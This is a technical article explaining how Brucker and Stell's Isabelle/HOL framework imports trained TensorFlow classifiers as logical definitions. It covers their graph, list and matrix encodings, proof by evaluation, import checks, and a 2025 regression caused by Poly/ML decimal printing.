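# Importing TensorFlow classifiers into Isabelle/HOL and proving their properties by evaluation

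## Trained classifiers, Isabelle/HOL and proof by computation

A neural network classifier is a function that maps a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant for higher-order logic. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in its formal language, and the software checks the proofs. Achim Brucker and Amy Stell, computer scientists at the University of Exeter, have built a framework that imports a trained network from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, as a definition in Isabelle's logic. A user can then prove statements about that definition, in many cases by having Isabelle calculate the network's outputs.

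### Neurons, layers and classes

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and applies an activation function φ to the total:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training searches for weights and biases that give good answers on example data. The designer chooses φ beforehand. The simplest choice is the identity, which TensorFlow calls "linear" and which leaves the total unchanged. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, v), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with 0. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. Unlike these functions, softmax needs the totals of a whole layer. It divides the exponential of each total by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1.

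A feedforward network passes values from the inputs through successive layers to the outputs, with no loops. In a dense layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, so a layer of m neurons with n inputs has n × m weights and m biases.

*Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) uses a network called compass that is small enough to follow by hand. It has nine inputs, a dense layer of three neurons and a dense layer of four, with 46 weights and biases in total. Both layers use the identity as their activation function. If the first input is 1 and the other eight are 0, the first neuron outputs its weight for the first input plus its bias, 0.66846 + 0.00708 = 0.67554, and the other two neurons in that layer output about 0.170 and 0.083. The last layer takes weighted sums of these three values and adds its biases, giving four outputs of roughly 0.553, −1.755,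 −0.486 and 0.794.

The network assigns an input to the class with the largest output. In the example, the fourth output is the largest, which makes the class 3 because positions in an Isabelle list start at 0. Brucker and Stell define a function that returns the earliest position of the list's maximum, so a tie goes to the lower-numbered class. They note that many classification networks use the maximum in this way without first scaling the outputs to lie between 0 and 1. Scaling with softmax would not change the class, since a larger total always has a larger exponential.

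Exponentials complicate exact calculation because eᵛ is irrational for every fraction v other than 0. For activation functions that contain an exponential, Brucker and Stell also define versions that replace it with a Taylor polynomial, such as 1 + v + v²/2 for degree 2. This polynomial is close to eᵛ near 0, but at v = −3 it is 2.5, whereas e⁻³ is about 0.05. If the totals for two classes are 0 and −3, the classifier therefore picks the first class with softmax but the second with the degree-2 version. A theorem about a network with the polynomial applies to the trained network only if the trained network also used the polynomial, or if someone separately proves that the difference does not matter.

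### The certification problem

The 46 numbers of the compass network determine everything it does, but nobody can tell from them what it is for. Brucker and Stell start from the problem this causes for certification. They cite BS EN 50128, which covers software for railway control and protection, and the Common Criteria, which cover the security of information technology. According to Brucker and Stell, the highest assurance levels of these standards require a formal, mathematical specification of the system, so that it can be formally verified. Developers must also be able to trace each requirement from its first statement to the test cases that exercise it in the implementation. The tools and techniques for verification and tracing apply to program code that people can read, and a trained network has no such code.

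Testing does not fully make up for the loss because it can miss adversarial examples. These are inputs that the network misclassifies even though they differ so slightly from correctly classified ones that a human expert would hardly notice. A test suite checks only individual points, so a network can pass every test and still misclassify an input very close to a tested one. In *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*, Brucker and Stell (2023) give autonomous cars and medical diagnosis as settings where an attacker could use such inputs to kill people.

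Brucker and Stell give the network a formal definition, so that statements about it have an exact meaning and can be proved. The definition fixes what the network computes, but somebody still has to specify what it ought to compute. This seems manageable for digits on a dot-matrix display, the example in the 2023 paper, since a designer can draw the intended pattern for each digit. It is much harder to see what formula would define "a photograph that contains a pedestrian". Part of their work therefore deals with properties that can be stated without fully specifying the task, for instance that the highest output should exceed the second highest by at least a given margin.

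### From the 2023 paper to the library entry

Alexander Bentkamp and colleagues had already used Isabelle to prove theorems about what deep and shallow network architectures can express, but they did not import trained networks. Brucker and Stell published their import mechanism in March 2023 in the proceedings of the Formal Methods conference in Lübeck, and demonstrated it on the digit classifier. The formalization and case studies behind *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* are on Zenodo, a public repository for research data.

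Work on interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers, followed in 2024. It became one of the main tools of Stell's doctoral thesis, submitted in July 2025. Stell (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning for High-Assurance Systems*, describes three encodings of a network (as a graph, as lists of layers and as matrices) and proves them equivalent, so that a user can convert between them. She also sets out three ways to verify a network: using an exact formula for its outputs, using interval analysis, and refining that analysis by splitting the intervals until the bounds are tight enough. Brucker reported in *Congratulations to Amy on passing her PhD viva!* that she passed the viva with minor corrections and would stay in his group.

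The formal development is now an entry, Neural_Networks, in the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), the refereed and maintained library of Isabelle developments. An early edition of its proof document, *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2025), is dated 17 November 2025, and a later one is dated 10 April 2026. Isabelle generates all of the document except the introduction from the checked theories, so the printed definitions are the ones the proofs use. Its examples are compass and a small classifier of lines on a grid. It does not include the digit classifier of 2023.

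### The kernel and oracles

Higher-order logic resembles a functional programming language with "for all" and "there exists" added. It has numbers, lists, functions on lists and functions that take other functions as arguments. A network can easily be represented as a function that takes a list of real numbers and returns either a list of real numbers or no result, for example if an input value is missing.

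To prove a theorem, a user states it and either spells out the steps or calls an automatic proof procedure. These procedures are large, complicated programs, and some surely contain bugs. Isabelle guards against such bugs with a design that goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant of the 1970s. Theorems are values of a protected data type that only the kernel, a small part of the system, can create. Each kernel operation corresponds to a rule of the logic; one, for example, takes the theorems "A" and "A implies B" and returns the theorem "B". A proof procedure outside the kernel may search for a proof in any way, but the kernel must carry out every step of the proof. If the procedure has a bug, the proof will probably fail. Proving a false theorem would require a fault in the kernel or in something it depends on, such as the compiler, the operating system or the hardware.

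That reduces what the reader has to trust, but the reader still relies on the kernel and the definitions. The kernel's use of multithreading once led to a soundness fault. A kernel also cannot check whether a definition is the one its author meant. If an import program put two weights in the wrong order, Isabelle would prove correct theorems about the wrong network.

An oracle is a program whose answers Isabelle accepts as theorems, as a deliberate exception to the rule that theorems must be derived in the kernel. An older Isabelle reference manual describes it as "a trusted external reasoner" that may create theorems, provided each one carries a description of the oracle's use. People use oracles for speed. Sending every multiplication in a network through the kernel as a chain of logical steps is slow, and an ordinary program can do the same arithmetic in a fraction of the time. The reader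 must then trust that program as well, but can find out which theorems depend on it because Isabelle keeps a record.

### Proving a statement by computing it

The claim that compass assigns the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) to class 3, for example, is an equation in the logic. The left side applies the network to the nine numbers and takes the position of the largest output, and the right side is 3. The equation is ground, meaning it has no free variables, and every symbol on the left has a definition that specifies how to calculate with it.

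So Isabelle can prove the equation by calculation, and nobody has to find a separate argument. It replaces the name of the network with its layers, puts in the nine numbers, multiplies and adds to get the four outputs, and looks up the position of the largest, which is 3. The equation now reads 3 = 3, which reduces to the logical constant True, and True is a theorem. The proof methods in Brucker and Stell's development also reduce the whole statement to True and then close the proof with the rule that True holds.

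Sometimes both sides of an equation have to be evaluated. Brucker and Stell define a check that runs a network on a list of test inputs and compares the results with a list of expected outputs. For each input, one side of the equation is the position of the network's largest output, and the other is the position of the largest expected output. Isabelle computes both and checks that they are equal. The method is the same as before, since it doesn't require the right-hand side to be a plain number.

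Isabelle can carry out such a calculation in three ways: rewriting with the simplifier, normalization by evaluation, and running generated code. They differ in speed and in how much of the work the kernel checks.

TensorFlow would also return class 3, and much sooner, but it calculates with 32-bit floating-point numbers and rounds as it goes. Isabelle reads each weight as an exact fraction (the first weight of compass is 6684626/10000000) and calculates with real numbers, so rounding errors do not build up. The theorem is therefore about an idealized network with the trained weights, and its outputs can differ slightly from those of the program that will run in the car or the railway signal. Brucker and Stell cite floating-point rounding as the reason they accept a match within an interval when comparing outputs with recorded predictions. This difference can change the predicted class only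 when the two largest outputs are nearly equal. In the compass example they are about 0.24 apart, far more than rounding could explain in such a small network.

Unlike a printed result, a theorem can also be used in further proofs. If each of nine inputs can only be 0 or 1, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. Proving that the network classifies each of them correctly, and that there are no others, gives a theorem about every input the network can receive. With 35 such inputs, as on a display of five by seven dots, there are more than 34 billion combinations, which is too many to check one at a time in practice.

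When the inputs are real numbers, no finite list of cases covers them all. A statement about all inputs in some range contains variables, so evaluation produces an expression such as a weighted sum of those variables instead of a number. If the activation functions are simple enough, the result is a closed form, an explicit formula for the outputs in terms of the inputs, and the proof can continue with ordinary algebra. Otherwise the proof has to use bounds on the outputs, which are computed with interval arithmetic.

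## From a TensorFlow file to a definition in the logic

Isabelle can calculate with a network only after it has been defined. Typing in the definition by hand is tedious even for compass, which has 46 weights and biases, and impractical for much larger networks. Brucker and Stell therefore wrote a command, `import_TensorFlow`, which builds the definition from the files TensorFlow saves after training.

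### The exported files

The command reads the format of TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow. People who train networks in Python can save them in this format with the tensorflowjs module. An export consists of a binary file and a file in JSON, a text notation for lists and named fields. The JSON file for compass gives the number of inputs, the layers in order, and the size and activation function of each layer. It also contains the training settings, such as the loss function and a learning rate of 1/1000, which no longer matter after training.

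The binary file stores the weights and biases as 32-bit floating-point numbers in little-endian order, with the least significant byte first. The file contains only the numbers, without names or brackets, so a program needs the weights manifest in the JSON file to interpret them. The manifest lists the name, shape and number type of each block of numbers in order. TensorFlow calls a layer's weight matrix its "kernel", which is unrelated to Isabelle's kernel.

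*Theory TensorFlow_Import*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, contains the import code and a small example. The example's manifest lists a 2 × 1 block of weights and then a single bias. The binary file stores these three numbers in 12 bytes, eight for the weights of the two inputs and four for the bias.

### The import step by step

To import compass as lists of layers, a user writes:

`import_TensorFlow compass file "model/model.json" as seq_layer_list`

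The first name is the one the network will have in Isabelle, and the word after "as" selects the encoding. Isabelle then runs Brucker and Stell's import program, which is in Standard ML, the language of Isabelle itself. The program works as follows:

1. It looks up the encoder, the procedure that will build the definition, in a table of registered encoders. If the user has not chosen one, it takes `json`. If the table has no encoder of the chosen name, the import stops with an error.
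2. It parses the JSON file with Nano JSON, an earlier AFP entry by Brucker.
3. It decodes the binary file and merges the numbers into the manifest. Where the manifest had only the shape 2 × 1, it now has the two weights.
4. It passes the merged JSON to the encoder, which defines the network in the logic.

The `json` encoder copies everything in the JSON file into the definition, including the learning rate. The result for compass fills several pages and is awkward to reason about. The other encoders produce a graph (`digraph_single` and a variant called `digraph`), lists of layers (`seq_layer_list`) or matrices (`seq_layer_matrix`). For these encoders, a function in the import code reduces the JSON to a list of layers, keeping only each layer's name, type, number of neurons, activation function, biases and weights. The imported compass has four layers, one more than the JSON file lists, because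 the import adds an output layer that passes its values on unchanged.

Other Isabelle theories can add encoders to the table, so someone who wants a new encoding can reuse the parser and the binary decoder and write only the last step.

### Three numbers that compute NOR

In the small example, the 12 bytes decode to the weights −4.7319 and −4.6107 and the bias 2.2737, rounded here to four places. With inputs x₁ and x₂, the neuron's total is

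2.2737 − 4.7319x₁ − 4.6107x₂

The bias makes the total positive when both inputs are 0. Each weight is negative and about twice the size of the bias, so a single input of 1 is enough to make the total negative. This matches NOR, the logical operation that gives 1 if neither input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

| x₁ | x₂ | Total | Hard sigmoid of the total | NOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.2737 | 0.955 | 1 |
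| 0 | 1 | −2.3370 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −2.4582 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −7.0689 | 0 | 0 |

The hard sigmoid is 0 for totals below −2.5, 1 for totals above 2.5, and 0.2v + 0.5 in between. Brucker and Stell's manual includes a Python script that uses it to train a single neuron on the truth table of NOR for 7,500 passes. The three numbers probably came from this script, since training with the hard sigmoid toward targets of 0 and 1 pushes the totals toward −2.5 and 2.5, and three of the four totals in the table are close to those values.

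### Layers and activation functions

The importer accepts input, dense and output layers. Its list of layer types does not include convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition and apply one small set of weights at many positions in an image. It also does not include recurrent layers, which contain loops.

The choice of activation functions is wider. The import code lists 18 of them, and 13 correspond to functions that TensorFlow offers by name:

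| TensorFlow name | Definition in Isabelle |
|---|---|
| linear | v |
| relu | max(0, v) |
| sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) |
| hard_sigmoid | 0 if v < −2.5; 1 if v > 2.5; otherwise 0.2v + 0.5 |
| tanh | sinh v / cosh v |
| softsign | v/(\|v\| + 1) |
| swish | v · sigmoid(v) |
| softplus | ln(1 + eᵛ) |
| elu | α(eᵛ − 1) if v ≤ 0; otherwise v |
| selu | as elu with α ≈ 1.673, and the result multiplied by about 1.051 |
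| exponential | eᵛ |
| gelu (approximate) | 0.5v(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(v + 0.044715v³))) |
| softmax | each eᵛ divided by the sum of eᵛ over the layer |

The other five are the sign function, a binary step (0 for inputs up to and including 0, and 1 for larger inputs), versions of sigmoid and softmax that use Taylor polynomials, and a ReLU with adjustable slope, threshold and upper limit. Brucker and Stell define only the approximate form of gelu. The exact form needs the error function from statistics, which they note is available in another AFP entry.

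The JSON file contains only the name of each activation function, so the import is correct only if that name means the same in TensorFlow and in Isabelle. Brucker and Stell matched their definitions to TensorFlow 2.8.0. Keras, the Python interface commonly used to build TensorFlow networks, changed hard_sigmoid in its later version 3, where the function has a slope of 1/6 and reaches 0 at −3 and 1 at 3. A network trained with the newer function would give different outputs under Isabelle's definition.

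### Facts proved during the import

Besides defining the network, the graph, list and matrix encoders have Isabelle prove that it is well formed. For lists of layers, the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory NN_Layers_List_Main* sets these conditions:

- The first layer is an input layer and the last is an output layer, with only internal layers between them.
- Every activation function in the network's table returns a list of the same length as the list it receives.
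- Every layer has at least one unit, and the number of values it receives is the number it expects.
- A dense layer has one bias and one list of weights per neuron, and each list has one weight per incoming value.
- The network's table contains the activation function of every dense layer.

Brucker and Stell proved that every network that meets these conditions returns a result exactly when the input list has the right length. The theorem applies to compass automatically after the import, so compass returns a result for every list of nine numbers and for no other list. The graph encoders prove corresponding facts, along with equations for the sets of neurons and connections that are useful in later proofs.

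The `nn_proof_mode` setting determines how Isabelle proves these facts. The default is normalization by evaluation. In the compass and grid examples, Brucker and Stell switch to executing generated code for the import, then switch back. The value `skip` leaves the facts out and `sorry` accepts them without proof, so anyone relying on an imported network should check which value its author used.

### Checking the definition against TensorFlow

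No theorem states that the definition has the same weights as the binary file, or that its layers are in the order TensorFlow uses. Stating such a theorem would require representing the file's bytes in the logic and defining the export format and 32-bit floating-point numbers there. Proving it for every file would require verifying the import program. Brucker and Stell's parser and encoders are ordinary ML programs without such a proof.

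Isabelle's kernel accepts the new network only as a definition, which gives a new name to an expression that already makes sense in the logic. A bug in the import programs can therefore produce the wrong network, but it cannot make a false statement provable.

The arrangement of the weights is an obvious place for such a bug. TensorFlow stores the first weight matrix of compass as nine rows of three numbers, one row per input. The list encoding needs three lists of nine, one per neuron, so the importer has to regroup the numbers. If it didn't, the proof of well-formedness for compass would fail because the sizes would be wrong. But in a layer with ten inputs and ten neurons, the sizes would be right either way, so Isabelle would accept a network with its weights in the wrong places.

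Brucker and Stell check the import by comparing outputs. A second command, `import_data_file`, reads a text file of numbers in rows and columns, such as one written by the `savetxt` function in Python's NumPy library, and defines it in Isabelle as a list of lists of real numbers. They use it to import test inputs and the trained network's TensorFlow predictions for them. They then run the Isabelle network on the same inputs and prove that its outputs agree with the predictions to within a small tolerance, such as 0.001. A wrong byte order, a missing regrouping, a wrong activation function or an error in the export from Python would very likely show up as a disagreement.

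They compare the outputs themselves and not just the classes, which can reveal import errors that leave the classes unchanged. Suppose the importer had swapped the two weights of the NOR neuron. The totals for (0, 1) and (1, 0) would be swapped, but both would still be negative, so the neuron would still compute NOR. But with the hard sigmoid, the output for (0, 1) would be 0.008 instead of 0.033, and a comparison with a tolerance of 0.001 would fail.

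Agreement on test inputs is still evidence, not proof, and its strength depends on the inputs. Compass is a simple case because its activation functions are all the identity. Each output is therefore a weighted sum of the nine input values plus a constant, which leaves ten unknown numbers per output. Ten suitably chosen test inputs, and no fewer, determine the whole function up to the tolerance. Networks with other activation functions usually have no such simple count.

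TensorFlow rounds, so a property of the definition may not hold for the program even when their outputs agree closely. Softsign, one of the functions in the table above, never decreases as its input grows, and one can prove this about the definition in Isabelle. Manino (2025) shows that the same formula in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic does decrease in places, for example near an input of 15. The values there differ only around the seventh decimal place, but that is enough to make the property false for the program.

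Brucker and Stell added a stricter check for the graph encoding of compass. They wrote out every neuron and connection by hand, with its weight or bias, and had Isabelle prove that the imported network equals the handwritten one. The list and matrix examples also contain handwritten networks, but those have different weights, and no lemma compares them with the imported network.

### Decimal weights and the failure of November 2025

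The strict check failed almost as soon as the entry was in the AFP. On 19 November 2025, two days after the date on the early edition of the proof document, Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson, told the Isabelle developers' mailing list that the entry was "badly broken" (Paulson 2025, *AFP entry Neural_Networks*). A proof compared a generated construction with an explicit one, and they were not identical, though they should have been.

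Brucker replied the same evening that this part of the theory was a regression test, a check meant to fail when a change elsewhere in the software alters a result, and that it had worked as intended. He had traced the change to Poly/ML, the Standard ML system on which Isabelle runs. Given the four bytes C5 10 E8 3B, Poly/ML returned 0.007082077209 in Isabelle2025 but 0.007082077 in the development version.

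These bytes encode the first bias of compass. Because the least significant byte comes first, they stand for the hexadecimal number 3BE810C5. Its first bit is 0, which means the value is positive. The next eight bits are the number 119, from which the floating-point standard subtracts 127 to get the exponent −8. The last 23 bits are the number 6,820,037, which the standard reads as a fraction of 2²³. The value is therefore

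(1 + 6820037/2²³) × 2⁻⁸ = 15208645/2³¹ = 0.00708207720890641…

Both versions of Poly/ML had the correct bits. Lammich (2025), a computer scientist who works with Isabelle, pointed out that only the printed form seemed to have changed, since both decimals have the same nearest 32-bit floating-point number. The shorter decimal does round to the stored value, because it is about 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ away, less than half the gap of about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ between neighboring floating-point numbers in this region. Brucker agreed with Lammich's explanation. Makarius (2025), Isabelle's lead developer, added that the handling of real numbers had changed between Poly/ML 5.9.1 and 5.9.2.

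A change in how the weights are printed could break a proof, because the importer reads them from their decimal digits. It stores each weight as a "decimal approximation", an ML data type for decimal numbers, and the encoder converts the digits to a fraction. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory NN_Digraph_Main* uses the same type for the weights and biases of graphs. In the logic, two fractions that differ in the tenth decimal place are different numbers. The comparisons with TensorFlow's predictions allow far larger differences, but the check against the handwritten network requires equality.

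Brucker announced that he and Stell would update the values in the theories, and they did. In an older copy of the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Compass_Digraph*, the handwritten value of the first bias is 7082077208906412/10¹⁸. In the April 2026 edition it is 7082077/10⁹, and the proof of equality has been restored.

The repair changed the expected values but not the import method. This is visible in the `json` version of compass, which contains the second layer's weights twice. The JSON file lists them in full as the layer's starting values, and the importer also decodes them from the binary file. The first weight therefore appears twice in the definition, as 0.04108836501836777 and as 0.041088365.

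The shorter decimals hardly affect the results. As long as a decimal rounds back to the stored number, it is off by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. In the earlier example, where compass receives a 1 and eight 0s, such errors change the outputs by less than a millionth, far less than the gap of 0.24 between the two largest outputs.

The same command applied to the same two files defines slightly different networks in Isabelle2025 and Isabelle2025-1, so a theorem about the imported network is about a different network in each version. This was noticed only because there was a handwritten copy of compass, and a user who imports a larger network will not have such a copy. The new values are also not always closer to those in the file. For example, one weight of compass is stored as exactly 101/1024, or 0.0986328125. The old handwritten definition had this number in full, but the new one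 has 0.09863281.

Paulson was surprised that the reading of a bit pattern could change from year to year, and asked how anyone could know that it would not change again. He later wondered whether anybody had formalized the conversion to decimals. The importer could avoid this conversion. Every finite 32-bit floating-point number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two, so an encoder could write the first bias exactly as it is in the file, as 15208645/2³¹, regardless of how Poly/ML prints it.

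## The network as a graph, as lists and as matrices

The word after "as" in the import command determines what kind of mathematical object the network becomes in Isabelle. The graph encoding has an entry for every neuron and every connection, like the diagrams in textbooks. The other two store the network as a sequence of layers, as TensorFlow does, with each layer's weights either in lists of numbers or in a matrix. All three should describe the same network, but they differ in how Isabelle calculates a prediction, what happens when an input has the wrong length, and how much work a proof takes.

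### Neurons and arcs

A directed graph consists of vertices and of arcs, each of which leads from one vertex to another. The University of Exeter's *Theory NN_Digraph* takes its directed graphs from an older AFP entry and uses neurons as the vertices. There are three kinds:

- `In` is an input and has only an identifier, which is a natural number.
- `Out` is an output and also has only an identifier.
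- `Neuron` has an identifier, a bias β, the name of an activation function φ, and a learning rate α, which has no effect on predictions.

Each arc has a weight ω, a source neuron and a target neuron. A network consists of a graph and a table that gives the function for each activation name. The compass graph has 20 neurons (nine inputs, seven neurons with a bias and four outputs) and 43 arcs. The two dense layers account for 39 of the arcs, and the other four have weight 1 and lead to the outputs.

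A valid network has to meet these conditions:

- It has finitely many neurons and arcs, and both ends of every arc are in the graph.
- No arc leads from a neuron to itself, and no two arcs have the same source and the same target.
- No two neurons have the same identifier.
- The source of every arc has a smaller identifier than the target.
- The `In` neurons are exactly those without incoming arcs, and the `Out` neurons are exactly those without outgoing arcs.
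- The table has a function for every activation name in the graph.

The fourth condition, that identifiers increase along every arc, makes the network feedforward. Without it, a graph could have an arc from neuron 1 to neuron 2 and another one back, since neither arc leads from a neuron to itself. The condition rules out all cycles, because the identifiers would have to increase all the way around a cycle and still end where they started. It does not exclude any feedforward network, because one can always number the neurons of a finite graph without cycles so that every arc leads from a lower number to a higher one.

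The importer builds the graph by adding arcs one at a time to an empty graph. If an arc would violate one of the first four conditions, the function for adding arcs returns the graph unchanged. Every graph built this way therefore meets those conditions, and the theory includes a proof of this for any list of arcs. The disadvantage is that the function gives no error message when it rejects a faulty arc.

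### Prediction in the graph

The graph encoding calculates a prediction backwards, starting from the arc that leads into an output. The value of an arc depends on its source:

1. If the source is an input, the value is the number at that input times the arc's weight.
2. If the source is a neuron with a bias, the function first calculates the values of all arcs into that neuron. It adds them up, adds the bias, applies the activation function and multiplies the result by the weight of the outgoing arc.

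The second case calls the same function for other arcs. Isabelle accepts such a recursive definition only with a proof that the calculation ends. Otherwise someone could define f(x) = f(x) + 1 and derive 0 = 1. Growing identifiers make this proof easy, since each step back leads to a neuron with a smaller identifier, and natural numbers cannot decrease forever. A comment in the theory gives this as the reason for the condition, which it calls "Not strictly necessary".

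The function also accepts invalid graphs, which may contain cycles, so its termination proof relies only on a counter, not on the identifiers. The counter starts at the number of arcs in the network and decreases by 1 with each step back. If it reaches 0 before the calculation gets to the inputs, the function reports an error. The identifiers ensure that this never happens in a valid network, because a path with growing identifiers can't use the same arc twice and so has no more arcs than the network.

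The conditions on identifiers and parallel arcs also matter for the sum. The function collects the values of the incoming arcs in a set, pairing each value with the identifier of the neuron it came from. Without the identifiers, two arcs that both had the value 0.5 would add only one element to the set, and the sum would be too small. The pairs stay distinct as long as no two neurons share an identifier and no two arcs connect the same pair of neurons.

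Following arcs backwards also repeats work, because the definition does not store a neuron's result for reuse. For the first output of compass, the function calculates 1 + 3 + 27 = 31 arc values. It does the same for each of the other three outputs, for a total of 124 values in a network with 43 arcs. The work grows with the number of paths from the inputs to the outputs, so inserting a dense layer of 100 neurons into a dense network multiplies it by about 100.

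Softmax does not fit into this scheme, because each neuron in the graph applies its activation function only to its own total. The table of the second graph encoder, `digraph`, can contain functions on whole lists, but the prediction function for this variant is a placeholder that returns an error for every input. Only `digraph_single`, whose activation functions each take a single total, can be used for predictions.

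### Layers made of lists

The layered encodings share one definition of a layer. Every layer has a name and a number of units, and `In` and `Out` layers have nothing else. An `Activation` layer also has the name of an activation function, which it applies without weights. A `Dense` layer also has an activation function, biases β and weights ω. The definition leaves the types of β and ω open, so Brucker and Stell can use it for both lists and matrices.

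In the list encoding, β is a list of numbers and ω is a list of lists, with one inner list for each neuron. The network consists of a list of layers and a table of activation functions. These functions take the totals of a whole layer, so this encoding supports softmax.

Isabelle checks the well-formedness conditions on the individual layers by going through the list and keeping track of n, the number of values that arrive at the current layer. At the start, n is the number of units in the input layer. If a dense layer with m units meets the conditions for n incoming values, n becomes m for the next layer. For compass, n is 9 at the input layer and the first dense layer, 3 at the second dense layer, and 4 at the output layer.

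Prediction starts with the list of inputs and goes through the layers in the same order. Each layer turns the list it receives into the list for the next one. Input and output layers pass the values on unchanged. For each neuron, a dense layer multiplies the incoming values by the neuron's weights, adds up the products and adds the bias. It then applies the activation function to the list of totals.

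Each weight takes part in exactly one multiplication, so compass needs 39 multiplications instead of the graph's 124.

### Layers made of matrices

The matrix encoding uses the vectors and matrices of Jordan_Normal_Form, an AFP library for linear algebra. The biases of a dense layer are a vector b, and the weights are a matrix W with one row per incoming value and one column per neuron. This is also how TensorFlow arranges them. With a row vector v of incoming values and the activation function f, the output of the layer is

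f(vW + b)

Brucker and Stell's library defines the product vW as the vector whose i-th entry is the dot product of v and the i-th column of W. The dot product is the sum of the products of matching entries, as in the list encoding.

The conditions for a valid network are the same as for lists, but with dimensions in place of lengths. A dense layer with m units and n inputs needs a vector of m biases and a matrix with n rows and m columns. Its activation function must return a vector of the same dimension as the one it receives.

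In Jordan_Normal_Form, the type of a matrix specifies the type of its entries but not its dimensions. All matrices of real numbers have the type `real mat`, and functions such as `dim_row` and `dim_col` return the dimensions, which are therefore terms (ordinary values that can appear in formulas). Isabelle can also put dimensions into types. A 9 × 3 matrix and a 3 × 4 matrix would then have different types, and Isabelle would reject a product of matrices with incompatible dimensions before anyone tried to prove something about it.

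Such types would be a problem for networks, because all elements of a list must have the same type. The two weight matrices of compass are 9 × 3 and 3 × 4, so they could not be in the same list of layers. A proof about all networks would also be difficult. It usually proceeds by induction on the list of layers, and the sizes change from layer to layer. Higher-order logic can quantify over numbers inside a formula, but not over types.

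When dimensions are terms, they have to appear in theorems. For example, Brucker and Stell prove that the product vW equals the corresponding calculation with lists. The lemma assumes that the rows of W have the right length, that the dimension of v equals the number of rows, and that W has at least one row and one column.

Brucker and Stell do define separate types of vectors and matrices with fixed dimensions for the part of the development about Lipschitz continuity, a bound on how much a function's output can change when its input changes. The bound needs a notion of distance, and Isabelle's general theory of distances applies to a type as a whole. The theory requires, for example, that a type have a single zero, whereas `real mat` contains a zero matrix of every size.

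### The NOR neuron in all three encodings

The NOR neuron from the import example is small enough to write out in full. The following versions leave out layer names and the learning rate and round the numbers to four places. As a graph, the network has four neurons and three arcs:

```
In 0
In 1
Neuron (identifier = 2, φ = hard sigmoid, β = 2.2737)
Out 3

0 → 2   weight −4.7319
1 → 2   weight −4.6107
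2 → 3   weight 1
```

As lists of layers, it has an input layer, a dense layer with one neuron and an output layer:

```
In (units = 2)
Dense (units = 1, φ = hard sigmoid,
       β = [2.2737],
       ω = [[−4.7319, −4.6107]])
Out (units = 1)
```

The matrix version has the same three layers, but the dense layer contains a vector and a matrix. The function `mat_of_cols_list 2` makes a matrix with two rows from a list of its columns, so here it produces a 2 × 1 matrix:

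```
In (units = 2)
Dense (units = 1, φ = hard sigmoid,
       β = vec_of_list [2.2737],
       ω = mat_of_cols_list 2 [[−4.7319, −4.6107]])
Out (units = 1)
```

For the input (0, 1), the graph function starts at the arc from 2 to 3 and finds two arcs into neuron 2, with the values 0 and −4.6107. The list function pairs 0 with −4.7319 and 1 with −4.6107, and the matrix function takes the dot product of (0, 1) with the only column of the weight matrix. In each case, adding the bias gives the total −2.3370 from the earlier table.

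### Inputs of the wrong length

A function in higher-order logic has a value for every argument of its type. The type "list of real numbers" contains lists of every length, so the prediction function must return something even if compass receives eight numbers instead of nine. Without a length check, the result would look ordinary but be meaningless. Isabelle's function for pairing two lists stops at the end of the shorter one, so the last weight of each neuron would have no effect.

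Brucker and Stell's prediction functions return an optional value, which is either `Some y` for a result y or `None`. In the layered encodings, each layer checks that it receives the expected number of values and that the table contains its activation function. If either check fails, the layer returns `None`, and all later layers pass it on. Brucker and Stell prove that a well-formed list network returns a result exactly when its input has the right length. They state the corresponding theorem for matrix networks in terms of the input vector's dimension.

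Once a network is known to be well-formed, repeating the check in every layer is unnecessary, so both layered encodings have a second prediction function that only does the arithmetic. Brucker and Stell prove that, for a well-formed network and an input of the right length, the checking function returns `Some y` where the second function returns `y`.

The graph function also returns an optional value, but a missing input does not make it return `None`. If the NOR network receives only the list [0], the arc from the second input produces an error. The function counts that arc as 0 when it adds up the arcs into neuron 2, so the total is 2.2737 and the network returns 0.955, as if the second input had been 0. For the same input, the list and matrix versions return `None`. The graph function also ignores surplus numbers in a list that is too long. A proof about the graph version should therefore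 state the length of the input as a separate assumption.

The result should also have the right length, with one number per unit of the output layer. The lemma `img_length` in the list theory states only that there is some list y such that, if y is the result, then y has the right length. Any list of the right length satisfies this, whether or not it is the result, and the proof relies on the existence of lists of every length. The matrix theory has a corresponding lemma with the same problem. The stronger statement, that the result itself has the right length, follows from the well-formedness conditions because a dense layer calculates one total per neuron and activation functions preserve the length, but a user who needs it has to prove it separately.

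### Converting between lists and matrices

To convert a dense layer from lists to matrices, Brucker and Stell turn the list of biases into a vector, make a matrix whose rows are the lists of weights, and transpose it so that each neuron has a column. They also wrap each activation function so that it converts its input vector to a list, applies the original function and converts the result back to a vector. The reverse conversion undoes these steps. Brucker and Stell prove three kinds of theorems about the conversions.

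The first kind of theorem concerns well-formedness. If a list network is well-formed, so is the matrix network made from it, and the same holds in the other direction. These theorems have no further assumptions.

The second kind states that converting a network and then converting it back gives the original. This requires the sizes of the layers to match. The conversion to matrices uses the length of the first neuron's list of weights as the number of incoming values, so if the second neuron had a longer list, its extra weights would be lost.

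The third kind is about predictions. Let N be a list network, M the matrix network made from it, and xs a list of inputs. Then N and M give the same result for xs, after conversion of the vector to a list, under these assumptions:

- The layers of N pass the size check described above, with the length of xs as the starting value of n.
- Every activation function in the table of N returns a list of the same length as the list it receives.
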